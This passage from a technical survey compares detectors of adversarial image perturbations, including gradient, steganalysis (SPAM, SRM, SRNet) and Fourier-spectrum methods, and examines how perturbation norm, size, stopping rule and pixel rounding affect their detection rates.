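| PGD, targeted | Infinity | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | L2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | L2 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DDN, untargeted | L2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DDN, targeted | L2 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

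The ImageNet results were nearly the same. The pixel detector scored 1.00 on all three infinity-norm attacks and 0.50 on all five L2 attacks. The gradient detector scored at least 0.98 on the L2 attacks and 0.71 on targeted PGD.

The gradient detector's scores differ a great deal across the three infinity-norm attacks. FGSM takes only one step, and the classifier still labelled 19 per cent of its images correctly, so many of the successful ones probably lay close to the boundary. Targeted PGD raises the probability of one chosen class, which pushes p towards 1. Untargeted PGD only has to lower the probability of the true class and may leave the rest divided among several others, which would explain why its images are easier to detect.

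To combine the detectors, Li and colleagues use the entropy of each one's output. If a detector gives probability q that an image is clean, its entropy is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The entropy is 1 when q = 0.5 and falls to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. The combined detector uses the verdict with the lower entropy, which, with two outcomes, is the one whose probability is further from 0.5. If the pixel detector gives an image a 55 per cent chance of being clean and the gradient detector gives it a 2 per cent chance, the entropies are 0.99 and 0.14, so the combined detector uses the gradient detector's verdict and flags the image.

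The rule works well if the weaker detector is unsure, but fails if that detector is confidently wrong. Training may have helped by making the pixel detector unsure about DeepFool images. If a pixel detector trains on equal numbers of clean and DeepFool images and cannot tell them apart, it minimises its loss by outputting 50 per cent every time, so the rule always uses the gradient detector's output. A pixel detector trained only on PGD might be confident that a DeepFool image was clean, because the image lacks the traces of PGD. Combining detectors can also add false alarms, which matter more once the attacker can choose the norm.

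### Why MNIST is different

On MNIST, the pixel detector scored 0.99 or 1.00 on every L2 attack. One reason is that the perturbations are larger than on CIFAR-10. Against unprotected classifiers, the untargeted DDN attack on MNIST had an L2 length of 0.787, compared with 0.45 for the targeted DDN attack on CIFAR-10. The MNIST perturbation is also spread over 784 values rather than 3,072, so its root-mean-square size is about 7.2 grey levels, compared with 2.1 on CIFAR-10. The gap would probably be wider if both attacks were targeted, since targeted attacks usually need larger perturbations.

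The backgrounds probably matter even more. Most of an MNIST image is uniformly black, so the natural variation σ there is close to zero, and even a tiny change has a very large ℓ²/σ² and is easy to detect. In a CIFAR-10 photograph with σ = 5 grey levels, the 2.1-level perturbation raises the average squared residual by about 17 per cent, which is well within the normal variation between photographs.

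The attack software could also contribute. The Carlini-Wagner formula ½(tanh(w) + 1) approaches 0 but never reaches it, so black background pixels may become slightly positive. Unless the experimenter rounds the images to whole grey levels, a network could learn to detect these small values instead of the perturbation.

Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures that also have black backgrounds, fit the explanation. In *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that a pixel detector scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the same kinds of L2 attack.

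### Stopping rule or norm?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, every infinity-norm attack has a fixed budget and every L2 attack seeks a small perturbation, so the results don't separate the effect of the norm from that of the stopping rule. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) had already tested the stopping rule separately in *Gradient Similarity*, using two versions of BIM under the infinity norm with the same ε. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps.

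On CIFAR2, a dataset of two CIFAR-10 classes, they measured how often an attack increased the norm of the loss gradient. BIM-A increased it for 93 per cent of images and BIM-B for only 2 per cent. Of the minimum-norm L2 attacks, DeepFool increased it for 100 per cent and Carlini-Wagner for 88 per cent. By this measure, BIM-A, an infinity-norm attack that stops at the boundary, resembles L2 attacks that do the same. The gap between BIM-A and BIM-B was smaller on MNIST, at 98 per cent against 64 per cent.

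BIM-A's perturbations were also much smaller, with an average L2 length of 1.32 on CIFAR2 compared with 4.42 for BIM-B. The stopping rule therefore affects pixel-domain detectors too. Dhaliwal and Shintre took the gradient with respect to the network's weights, whereas input sensitivity uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. In the two-class case, both gradients contain the factor 1 − p, so both should shrink as the classifier becomes more confident.

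In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) tested a gradient detector that needed no attacked images for training. They set a threshold on the norm of the gradient of the model's outputs, aiming for false alarms on 5 per cent of clean images. Then they perturbed CIFAR-10 images only until the classifier mislabelled them. The detector flagged 96 per cent of the PGD images, all the Carlini-Wagner images and 6 per cent of the clean ones. The perturbations had similar median L2 lengths, 0.31 for PGD and 0.34 for Carlini-Wagner. A gradient detector can evidently catch PGD easily if the attack stops early enough.

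Lust and Condurache found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUC of 0.997 on BIM-B but only 0.847 on BIM-A. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it scored 0.9996 and 0.919. Their method differs in that it first blurs the image slightly, then computes the loss gradient on the blurred copy using the label predicted for the original. If blurring removes the perturbation, the copy no longer fits the wrong label and the gradient becomes large, even if the original image was deep inside the wrong class.

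Another explanation is that the detector may have learned in training that BIM-B produces unusually small gradients. It was trained on examples of the same attack it was later tested on, using a separate gradient norm for each layer. An image far from the boundary looks normal only if its gradient falls within the normal range. If the gradient is below that range, a detector that checks for very low values as well as very high ones may catch the image.

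The size of a perturbation alone can change how well a pixel-domain detector detects it. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) tested a detector that uses natural scene statistics, which are regularities in the pixels of ordinary photographs. Against PGD limited by the L1 norm, the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.50 at a limit of 5 to 0.77 at a limit of 30.

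No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' comparison with the stopping rule held fixed, although recent work provides parts of the method. Scionis and colleagues define the minimum-norm problem for a general p-norm, which allows a comparison of infinity-norm and L2 attacks that both stop at the boundary. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) tests detection with only one fixed-budget attack, AutoPGD, under the L0, L1, L2 and infinity norms. A full test would run both fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks under the infinity norm and L2.

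### The effect of training examples

L2 perturbations leave a trace in the pixels of a photograph, even when Li and colleagues' pixel detector misses it. On the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51, about chance level, while PixelDefend, which they also tested, scored between 0.70 and 0.84. PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a model of how pixels normally follow one another, to estimate how probable an image is.

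X-Ensemble, a later system by Wang and colleagues, weakens the claim further. The team includes all three people who wrote the earlier paper. The system has one pixel detector and four detectors that use different maps of how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. Each detector learns to classify images as clean, L2 attacks or infinity-norm attacks. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, then combines the detectors' outputs into a single verdict.

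When Wang and colleagues trained the system on all eight versions of the attacks, the pixel detector scored between 0.83 and 0.97 on the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. PixelDefend's scores on these attacks were identical in the two papers, so the attacked images were probably the same or very similar, and the improvement probably came from the training. Large infinity-norm perturbations may have helped the network find features that also reveal small L2 ones.

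The gradient detector's weakness shrank too. The simplest of the four maps gave AUCs of 0.99 on untargeted PGD and 0.93 on targeted PGD, up from 0.86 and 0.64 for the earlier gradient detector. This map uses the gradient of the predicted class's logit rather than that of the loss. The logit's gradient lacks the factor 1 − p, so it doesn't necessarily vanish when the classifier is confident. On DeepFool, where that factor had been useful, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.89.

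Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the whole ensemble on FGSM alone, on DeepFool alone and on both, then tested them on attacks that they hadn't used in training. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Test attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on DeepFool | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| PGD, targeted | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
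| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DDN, targeted | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One-pixel attack | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The version trained on FGSM failed on L2 attacks even though it had the gradient maps, so the detector also needed suitable training examples. The version trained on DeepFool scored 0.39 on untargeted PGD, which means it usually rated those images as less suspicious than clean ones. That would make sense if it had learned to flag images near the boundary, because PGD images can lie further from the boundary than clean images do.

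Detectors can avoid these blind spots. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), detectors attached to a classifier's inner layers and trained on an iterative attack also detected DeepFool relatively well, though those trained on DeepFool detected other attacks poorly. On Fashion-MNIST, X-Ensemble trained only on FGSM scored between 0.73 and 0.93 on the Carlini-Wagner and DDN attacks.

Results on the one-pixel attack, which despite its name changed three pixels in these tests, give an early indication of how detectors handle L0 attacks. X-Ensemble, which was trained without any such attacks, scored 0.83 on CIFAR-10, barely above PixelDefend's 0.81. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, where X-Ensemble scored 0.82 and PixelDefend 0.61.

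Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is relevant to the boundary explanation. They built L2 attacks against a different classifier and kept the images that also fooled the protected one. On these images, the AUC of the simplest gradient detector fell from 0.89–0.99 to 0.70–0.80. The images lie near the other classifier's boundary but may be well past the protected classifier's boundary. But the pixel detector's scores also fell, so the mismatch between training and test attacks must explain part of the drop.

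All these results assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector. When Li and colleagues let the attacker optimise against the detectors too, protection weakened considerably, and some attacks succeeded most of the time. The high AUCs apply to the images that existing attacks produce, and an attacker can look for others.

### Exact zeros in Carlini-Wagner images

Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, found that Carlini-Wagner infinity-norm attacks on three ImageNet classifiers produced images in which most values were exactly zero. Clean images had at most 0.1 zeros on average, while attacked images had about 178,000 out of 268,203 values on InceptionV3 and about 150,000 out of 150,528 on ResNet50 and VGG19. A detector could apparently catch these attacks by counting zeros.

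The trace almost certainly comes from the implementation. Lindqvist counted the zeros after each classifier's preprocessing, when zero no longer means black. InceptionV3 rescales values to run from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey. ResNet50 and VGG19 subtract an average colour, which leaves values between roughly −124 and 151. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that produced the attacks, calculated its own clipping range, and the attack seems to have clipped all values to between 0 and 1. On InceptionV3, positive values stayed the same and negative ones became zero. On the other two classifiers, most of the normal range fell outside these limits, so the images came out almost blank.

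The average maximum change on ResNet50 and VGG19 was about 144 grey levels, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own infinity-norm attack on CIFAR-10 needed only two or three. The blank images fooled the classifiers because they no longer showed anything, so they are not evidence of how detectable a small infinity-norm perturbation is.

The same clipping may also explain why, on ResNet50 and VGG19, the study's FGSM and PGD attacks moved values by ε towards the range from 0 to 1. FGSM should move each value according to the sign of its gradient, which need not always point towards zero. Lindqvist proposed flagging an image if none of its values lies within ε of either end of the permitted range, and with ε = 8 this rule wrongly flagged only 21 of 1,000 clean images. But the rule would miss an attack that clipped correctly, because many black and white pixels would remain at the ends of the range.

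Lindqvist found no comparable regularity in the pixels of Carlini-Wagner L2 images. Those images came from a different library, CleverHans, so the difference could be due to the library rather than the norm. A simple check would be to pass clean images through the attack software with the perturbation set to zero, since any trace left in them could only come from the software.

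## Steganalysis features on ImageNet photographs

Hiding a message in a photograph and altering it to attack a classifier both make small changes after the photograph was taken. Steganalysis has long had tools for finding such changes, and on ImageNet photographs they detect many small L2 perturbations, the kind that Li and colleagues' pixel detector missed.

### Why hidden-message detection carries over

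LSB matching, a common way to hide a message in an image, stores each bit of the message in the last binary digit of a pixel value. If the digit already equals the bit, the value stays the same. Otherwise the value moves up or down by one grey level at random. About half of the values that carry a bit therefore change. FGSM with ε at one grey level similarly changes every value by one grey level, and Goodfellow and colleagues called their attack a sort of "accidental steganography".

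Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) explain in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* that a hidden message can be detected because the changes it adds lack the dependence found between the noise in neighbouring pixels of a photograph. Noise in a camera sensor is nearly independent from one pixel to the next, but it becomes dependent when the camera fills in missing colours, removes noise and filters the picture.

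An adversarial perturbation follows the classifier's gradient, so it is not random. But the gradient has little to do with the camera's processing, and the perturbation should therefore disturb the dependence as well.

How well steganalysis features work depends on the photographs. Pevný and colleagues describe noisy images, such as film scans, as much harder for steganalysis than JPEG-compressed ones. ImageNet consists mostly of JPEG files, so it is probably a favourable test for them.

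### The SPAM feature

Pevný and colleagues' SPAM feature set describes how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another. Computing the features takes four steps, shown here for one row of a greyscale image.

1. Subtract each pixel from the one before it: Aⱼ = Xⱼ − Xⱼ₊₁. This removes most of the picture's content, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.
2. Limit the differences to the range from −3 to 3. Larger ones come mainly from edges and are too rare to give reliable statistics.
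3. For each pair of successive differences, estimate how often each value comes next: M(x | y, z) = Pr(Aⱼ₊₂ = x | Aⱼ₊₁ = y, Aⱼ = z). These are second-order transition probabilities. With seven possible values for each difference, there are 7³ = 343 of them.
4. Repeat this in eight directions. Average the four horizontal and vertical results, then the four diagonal ones, which gives 2 × 343 = 686 features.

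The first step works because the difference between two neighbouring pixels hardly depends on how bright they are. Pevný and colleagues checked this on about 10,700 photographs, so they could replace the 65,536 possible pairs of grey levels with 511 possible differences.

The following row comes from a smooth area, such as a patch of sky. The attack moves each value by one grey level.

| | Values |
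|---|---|
| Clean row | 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 104, 104 |
| Differences | −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −1, 0 |
| Perturbation | +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Attacked row | 101, 100, 100, 103, 101, 104, 105, 103 |
| Differences | 1, 0, −3, 2, −3, −1, 2 |

In the clean row, the pair (−1, 0) is followed by another value twice, and both times that value is −1, so the estimated transition probability is 1. The attacked row does not contain that pair. It has sequences such as −3, 2, −3, which are rare in a smooth area.

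The alternation occurs because each pixel inside the row enters two differences, and raising it by one lowers the first by one and raises the second by one. If neighbouring pixels change independently, the changes in successive differences have a correlation of −0.5. The outline of an object, by contrast, produces one large difference without an opposite one beside it. A detector that uses the order of the differences therefore has more information than an energy test.

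The features need a large image because the 343 probabilities are estimated from runs of three differences. A 32 × 32 greyscale image has 928 horizontal runs, on average fewer than three for each probability. A 224 × 224 image has 49,504, about 144 for each.

### The Spatial Rich Model

Pevný and colleagues also tried several more elaborate filters in place of the simple difference, but none was consistently better. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) uses many filters at once. Fridrich and Kodovský (2012) built it as a union of many smaller models of image noise in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*.

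SRM predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways. One predictor copies the adjacent pixel, which gives the same differences as SPAM. A predictor that averages the pixels on either side would leave a residual of 0 on a steady slope such as 100, 102, 104, where adjacent pixels differ by 2. Other residuals are the minimum or maximum of several simpler ones. SRM then rounds the residuals to a few levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs. This gives 34,671 features, about 50 times as many as SPAM.

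### Detection rates on VGG-16

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018, published at CVPR 2019), Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied both feature sets to untargeted attacks on VGG-16, a convolutional network. They used 40,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 25,000 were for training and 10,000 for testing. FGSM and BIM used limits of 2 to 8 grey levels, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner minimised the L2 norm.

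Liu and colleagues also made an enhanced version of each feature set that gives more weight to the pixels an attack seems most likely to change. They estimated which pixels these were from the classifier's gradients or by attacking the image themselves. The table gives the percentage of attacked images caught, followed by the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | FGSM, ε = 2 | BIM, ε = 2 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
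|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94 / 5 | 94 / 6 | 85 / 14 | 68 / 30 |
| Enhanced SPAM | 97 / 3 | 96 / 3 | 86 / 11 | 83 / 20 |
| SRM | 98 / 2 | 97 / 3 | 95 / 6 | 91 / 12 |
| Enhanced SRM | 98 / 2 | 97 / 3 | 95 / 5 | 93 / 8 |
| Activation detector | 83 / 17 | 80 / 23 | 60 / 42 | 52 / 47 |

The false-positive rates differ so much that the detection rates alone understate the gap between the attacks. For a rough comparison, suppose that the scores of clean and attacked images follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. At a common false-positive rate of 5 per cent, SPAM would then detect about 94 per cent of the FGSM images, 67 per cent of the DeepFool images and 25 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner images. The corresponding figures would be about 99, 94 and 81 per cent for plain SRM, and 99, 95 and 90 per cent for enhanced SRM.

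The detection gap between FGSM and Carlini-Wagner therefore falls from 69 points with SPAM to 18 with SRM and 9 with enhanced SRM. Most of the improvement comes from describing the pixels better, which doesn't require the classifier. Small L2 perturbations evidently leave a trace in photographs, but weak features don't capture it.

Raising ε from 2 to 8 grey levels multiplies the energy of FGSM's perturbation by 16, but SPAM's average error on clean and attacked images falls only from 5.4 to 2.9 per cent. The remaining errors may come from noisy or heavily textured photographs.

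The enhanced features no longer depend on the pixels alone, because the weights come from the attacked classifier. They also take a lot of computation. For Carlini-Wagner, Liu and colleagues estimated the weights by running the attack towards 100 different target classes. Their explanation, that pixels with large gradients are more likely to change, makes sense for the L2 attacks but not for FGSM, which changes nearly every value by ε regardless of the size of its gradient. The weights still improved detection of FGSM, so they may also carry some information about how the classifier responds to the image.

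Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth's activation detector, in the last row, looks for unusual patterns in the classifier's late layers. Although response-based, it performed close to chance on Carlini-Wagner attacks. A detector can easily catch an image near the decision boundary only if it measures something that changes there.

All these figures come from detectors trained and tested on the same attack, and the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Liu and colleagues argued that attackers could not directly target their method because it is not a neural network, but *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later reduced a simple SPAM detector to chance level.

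### Rounding to whole grey levels

Most attacks compute with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) reports that 88 per cent of the 25 papers it reviewed from 2019 computer-vision conferences proposed attacks whose output was not a valid digital image.

The original value x is a whole number, so rounding the attacked value x + u gives x plus the rounded change. A change smaller than half a grey level disappears, and one between 0.5 and 1.5 becomes 1. FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount, ε, so rounding affects nearly all of its changes in the same way. Rounding removes the whole perturbation at ε = 0.4, but at ε = 0.6 it increases every change to a full grey level, which multiplies the energy by 2.8. Rounding has no effect when ε is a whole number, such as 2 or 8.

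Rounding to whole grey levels affects small L2 perturbations most. The best attacks on ImageNet produce perturbations with a median L2 norm of about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 25.5 grey levels. Across the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.07 grey levels. If the changes followed a Gaussian distribution, almost certainly none would reach half a grey level, and rounding would restore the original image. Real perturbations are more uneven, so a few changes might remain after rounding.

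Rounding affects a perturbation of the same length differently on a small image. On CIFAR-10 the root-mean-square change is 0.46 grey levels, so rounding would leave about 28 per cent of the values changed and increase the total energy by roughly a third. In the random-perturbation model that Bonnet and colleagues use, rounding reduces the energy when the root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 grey levels and increases it above that value.

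Rounding can defeat larger perturbations too, if the attack has stopped at the decision boundary. In one example, Bonnet and colleagues perturbed a picture of a baseball to fool a robustly trained ResNet-50. The root-mean-square change was almost 10 grey levels, but after ordinary rounding the network labelled the picture correctly again.

A detection study that ignores rounding can therefore err in either direction. If the attacked images keep their fractional values and the clean ones do not, a detector can learn to recognise fractions. Bonnet and colleagues remark that checking for whole numbers would be the simplest defence and would block most attacks. If the experimenter rounds the attacked images without retesting them on the classifier, some may no longer fool it. Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding creates another artefact, because even a tiny negative change then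 lowers a pixel value by a full grey level.

Liu and colleagues do not mention rounding pixel values to whole numbers. Rounding makes no difference to their FGSM and BIM images, which were made with whole-number steps, but it could have affected the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results. The public extractor on Binghamton University's *SPAM features* page takes greyscale PNG images, so anyone using it would normally have to round first.

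The published results put an upper bound on the share of attacked images that rounding could have restored exactly. If that share is q, a pixel detector would classify each restored image the same way as its original, so its average accuracy could not exceed 1 − q/2. Plain SRM had an average accuracy of 89.5 per cent on Carlini-Wagner, so q was at most about 21 per cent.

### Detection of valid 8-bit images

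Bonnet and colleagues' steganalysis study used four attacks (FGSM, L2 PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DDN) and three detectors (SRNet and two SRM detectors). They trained all three detectors only on FGSM. Every successful attack fooled the classifier with whole-number pixel values. They increased the FGSM perturbation only until the attack succeeded, rather than using a large fixed budget. For Carlini-Wagner and DDN, they kept the successful version with the least distortion.

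The next table gives the mean L2 length in grey levels and the detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The third column gives the share of values changed, calculated from the length on the assumption that every change is exactly one grey level. The squared length then equals the number of changed values. For FGSM, 286² = 81,796, which is 54 per cent of the 150,528 values in an image.

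| Attack | Mean L2 length | Values changed, if all by one level | SRM | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 54% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| L2 PGD | 84 | 5% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 97 | 6% | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 23% | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

The shares are approximate because some changes are larger than one level and the lengths are averages over many images. Each SPAM probability covers four neighbouring values. If the changes fell at random, a group of four would contain at least one change 96 per cent of the time for FGSM and about 18 per cent of the time for L2 PGD.

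SRNet was nevertheless almost equally good at detecting all four attacks. With about 700 successful attacks of each kind, the standard error is roughly one percentage point, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The two SRM detectors were slightly worse at detecting L2 PGD than FGSM, by 7 and 2 points.

Rounding may partly explain why the norm matters so little here. It turns both an infinity-norm perturbation below one grey level and a small L2 perturbation into scattered changes, most of them by a single level, so the two differ mainly in how many values change and where. The stopping rule is also similar for both norms, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. These results are some of the best evidence that a strong pixel-domain detector can catch L2 attacks about as well as infinity-norm ones, although they cover only one infinity-norm attack and one classifier.

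The result is surprising by the standards of hidden-message detection. LSB matching changes 5 per cent of the values when it hides a message of about 0.1 bits per value. In 2010, Pevný and colleagues described even messages of 0.25 bits per value as difficult to detect reliably. SRNet is a much later detector, and changes to JPEG photographs are easier to detect, but adversarial changes probably also have a structure that random message bits lack.

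Energy also does not predict which attacks are detected more often. DDN had less than half of FGSM's energy, yet all three detectors caught more of its images, even though they had trained on FGSM. L2 PGD needed perturbations with a mean length of 112 against a robustly trained EfficientNet, compared with 84 against the ordinary network, but SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3 to 87.5 per cent. SRNet had trained on attacks against the ordinary network, which may account for some of the drop.

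Location matters as well: placing the changes in textured regions lowers detection.

### Why the two studies differ

Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the high SRM detection rates that Liu and colleagues reported. They suggest that their attacks were finer or that rounding caused the difference.

For FGSM, the size of the attack is a good explanation. At the earlier study's lowest limit, 2 grey levels, the perturbation of a 224 × 224 image has an L2 length of up to 776. This is 2.7 times the length in the later study, which means over seven times the energy. At 8 grey levels, the maximum energy is nearly 120 times that in the later study.

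The choice of threshold explains part of the gap between the two studies on Carlini-Wagner images. SRM detected 91 per cent of these images in the first study and 69 per cent in the second, but the first study had a false-positive rate of 12 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, its detection rate would be about 81 per cent, under the Gaussian assumption used above.

Differences in training probably explain some of the remaining 12 points. Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, while Bonnet and colleagues tested every attack on detectors trained on FGSM. Bonnet's setup is more realistic, because a defender rarely knows which attack is coming.

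Detection also depends on how the features handle colour. Bonnet and colleagues computed plain SRM on the luminance, a weighted average of red, green and blue. Blue has a weight of only about 0.11 in the usual formula, so changing a blue value by one grey level barely affects the luminance. The colour version, which *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images* introduced, also counts combinations of residuals across the three channels. Its detection rate was 11 to 16 percentage points higher for each attack.

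There is a similar disagreement about DDN. According to *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021), SRM cannot effectively detect DDN or the elastic-net attack EAD, because their perturbations are so slight. Bonnet and colleagues detected 80 per cent of their DDN images with plain SRM, but they limited each attack to 200 iterations, and their DDN perturbations were almost twice as long as the Carlini-Wagner ones. DDN can evidently produce perturbations of different sizes, so a detection rate for a named attack should be reported with the measured length of the perturbations.

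The classifiers also differed, and neither study varied one factor at a time, so their results don't show exactly how much rounding contributed.

### Residual-based detectors in 2025 and 2026

Hand-made filters remain in use in a related field, the detection of AI-generated images. *S^2F-Net* (2026) applies 30 fixed SRM filters to each colour channel, and a neural network learns from the resulting 90 residual maps. SRNet instead learns its filters, a change that *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as part of a general move from hand-made features to deep learning.

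*ForensicsSAM* (2025), a system for finding forged regions in photographs, adds a small network that looks for adversarial traces directly in the colour image, without special filters. Its training pulls together the features of clean images, both real and forged, and pushes those of attacked images away.

*Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) applies the idea of a residual to a model's features. It blurs, crops and flips an image, then compares an AI-image detector's features and outputs before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. This response-based method is closer to feature squeezing than to SPAM.

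Heavy-tailed residuals can be a misleading sign of attack. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) measured the kurtosis of high-frequency residuals. The kurtosis averaged 3.17 in real photographs, close to the Gaussian value of 3, and ranged from 5.8 to 19.4 in seven adversarial fake images. But it averaged 22.4 in the fake images the detector caught, higher than in any of the seven. The heavy tails therefore seem to come from the image generator, and a test for them might miss an attack on a real photograph.

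Ordinary noise can make harmless features look attacked. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies this problem in networks split between two machines, which pass features over a noisy connection. The detector rebuilds the features with a model of normal data and examines the residual. To account for transmission noise, it also learns what residuals normally look like under that noise.

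## Fourier-spectrum detectors and the size of AutoAttack's perturbations

Steganalysis features compare each pixel with its close neighbours, whereas a Fourier transform describes the whole image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Detectors based on the Fourier transform catch infinity-norm attacks at the usual budget almost perfectly but miss most minimum-norm L2 attacks. They also miss infinity-norm attacks when the perturbation is small enough, so they are useful for separating the effect of size from the effect of the norm.

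### How the detector works

For one colour channel X of N × N pixels, the transform produces N² complex numbers, called coefficients:

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)

The sum runs over all pixel positions m and n from 0 to N − 1. Each coefficient describes one wave. Its magnitude is the wave's strength, and its phase determines where the peaks fall.

*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) applies a Fourier transform to each of an image's three colour channels and keeps only the magnitudes, which gives 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. A logistic regression then uses a learned weighted sum of the magnitudes to classify the image as clean or attacked. The detector doesn't need the attacked classifier.

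The Fourier transform is linear, so the coefficients of an attacked image are F(x) + F(δ). The transform helps detection by separating the frequencies where a photograph is strong from those where it is weak. A photograph's amplitude falls off steeply with frequency, roughly as a power law, as *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes. The transform doesn't amplify the perturbation, since the squared magnitudes of F(δ) always add up to N² times the perturbation energy.

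If every value in a 32 × 32 channel moves up or down by 8 grey levels at random, the perturbation has a typical magnitude of 32 × 8 = 256 at every frequency. At a low frequency where the photograph has a magnitude of 5,000, this makes almost no difference. At a high frequency where the photograph has a magnitude of 160, about what noise with σ = 5 would produce, the typical combined magnitude rises to about 300. If every value moves by only one grey level, the perturbation's typical magnitude is 32, and the combined magnitude rises from 160 to 163.

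Real perturbations aren't random, but PGD's are spread quite evenly across the Fourier spectrum. A figure in Lorenz's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, shows that the average change in magnitude caused by AutoAttack's PGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images varies only about twofold across the spectrum.

Bounding the infinity norm doesn't guarantee this spread. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) includes a control perturbation made from two smooth sine waves, with the same maximum change as its FGSM and PGD attacks. All of the control's energy is in four low-frequency coefficients per channel, where the energy of photographs is also high and varies widely. Whether a Fourier detector catches an attack therefore depends on the perturbation's frequencies as well as its total energy.

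Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies matter for detection. On BIM, coefficients from either of the two middle quarters of the index range gave an AUC of about 0.98, while those from the first and last quarters gave 0.54 and 0.59. They concluded that attacks mainly affect medium frequencies, but they may have misread the index. In the formula above, with N = 32, frequency rises up to index 16 and then falls again, because the higher indices mirror the lower ones. If the quarters follow that numbering, the two middle ones hold the highest frequencies. This mirroring would explain why the scores come in nearly matching pairs. A photograph also hides a perturbation least at high frequencies.

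### Results with the customary attacks

Harder and colleagues attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and kept only the successful attacks, which gave about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. FGSM, BIM and PGD used an infinity-norm limit of 0.03, or 7.65 grey levels. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner minimised the L2 norm. The next table gives the AUC of the image detector and of two detectors that apply the same transform to the classifier's inner layers.

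| Attack | Image magnitudes | Layer magnitudes | Layer phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| DeepFool | 0.609 | 0.803 | 0.922 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.561 | 0.777 | 0.933 |

The logistic regression did barely better than chance on all five attacks when it used the phase of the image itself, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.53. With phases from the inner layers, it detected most of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples that the image detector missed.

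Phase may not be the reason. When Harder and colleagues tested the layers in groups, the AUC on DeepFool rose steadily with depth, and in the last group it was 0.948 for magnitudes and 0.942 for phases. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, magnitudes had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.93 on the two L2 attacks, against 0.84 for phases. The useful information is probably in the activations themselves, which show how the classifier responds to the image. VGG-16's last feature maps on CIFAR-10 are at most 2 × 2, so a Fourier transform can extract little from them.

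A more powerful detector improved the CIFAR-10 results somewhat. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Raval and colleagues, 2021) gave a convolutional network the Fourier magnitudes and phases and a map of local randomness. Its AUC was 0.77 on DeepFool and 0.68 on Carlini-Wagner. But on ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, its accuracy on the same two attacks was 51.8 and 50.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy on those photographs was 98.8 per cent for FGSM and 96.7 per cent for PGD.

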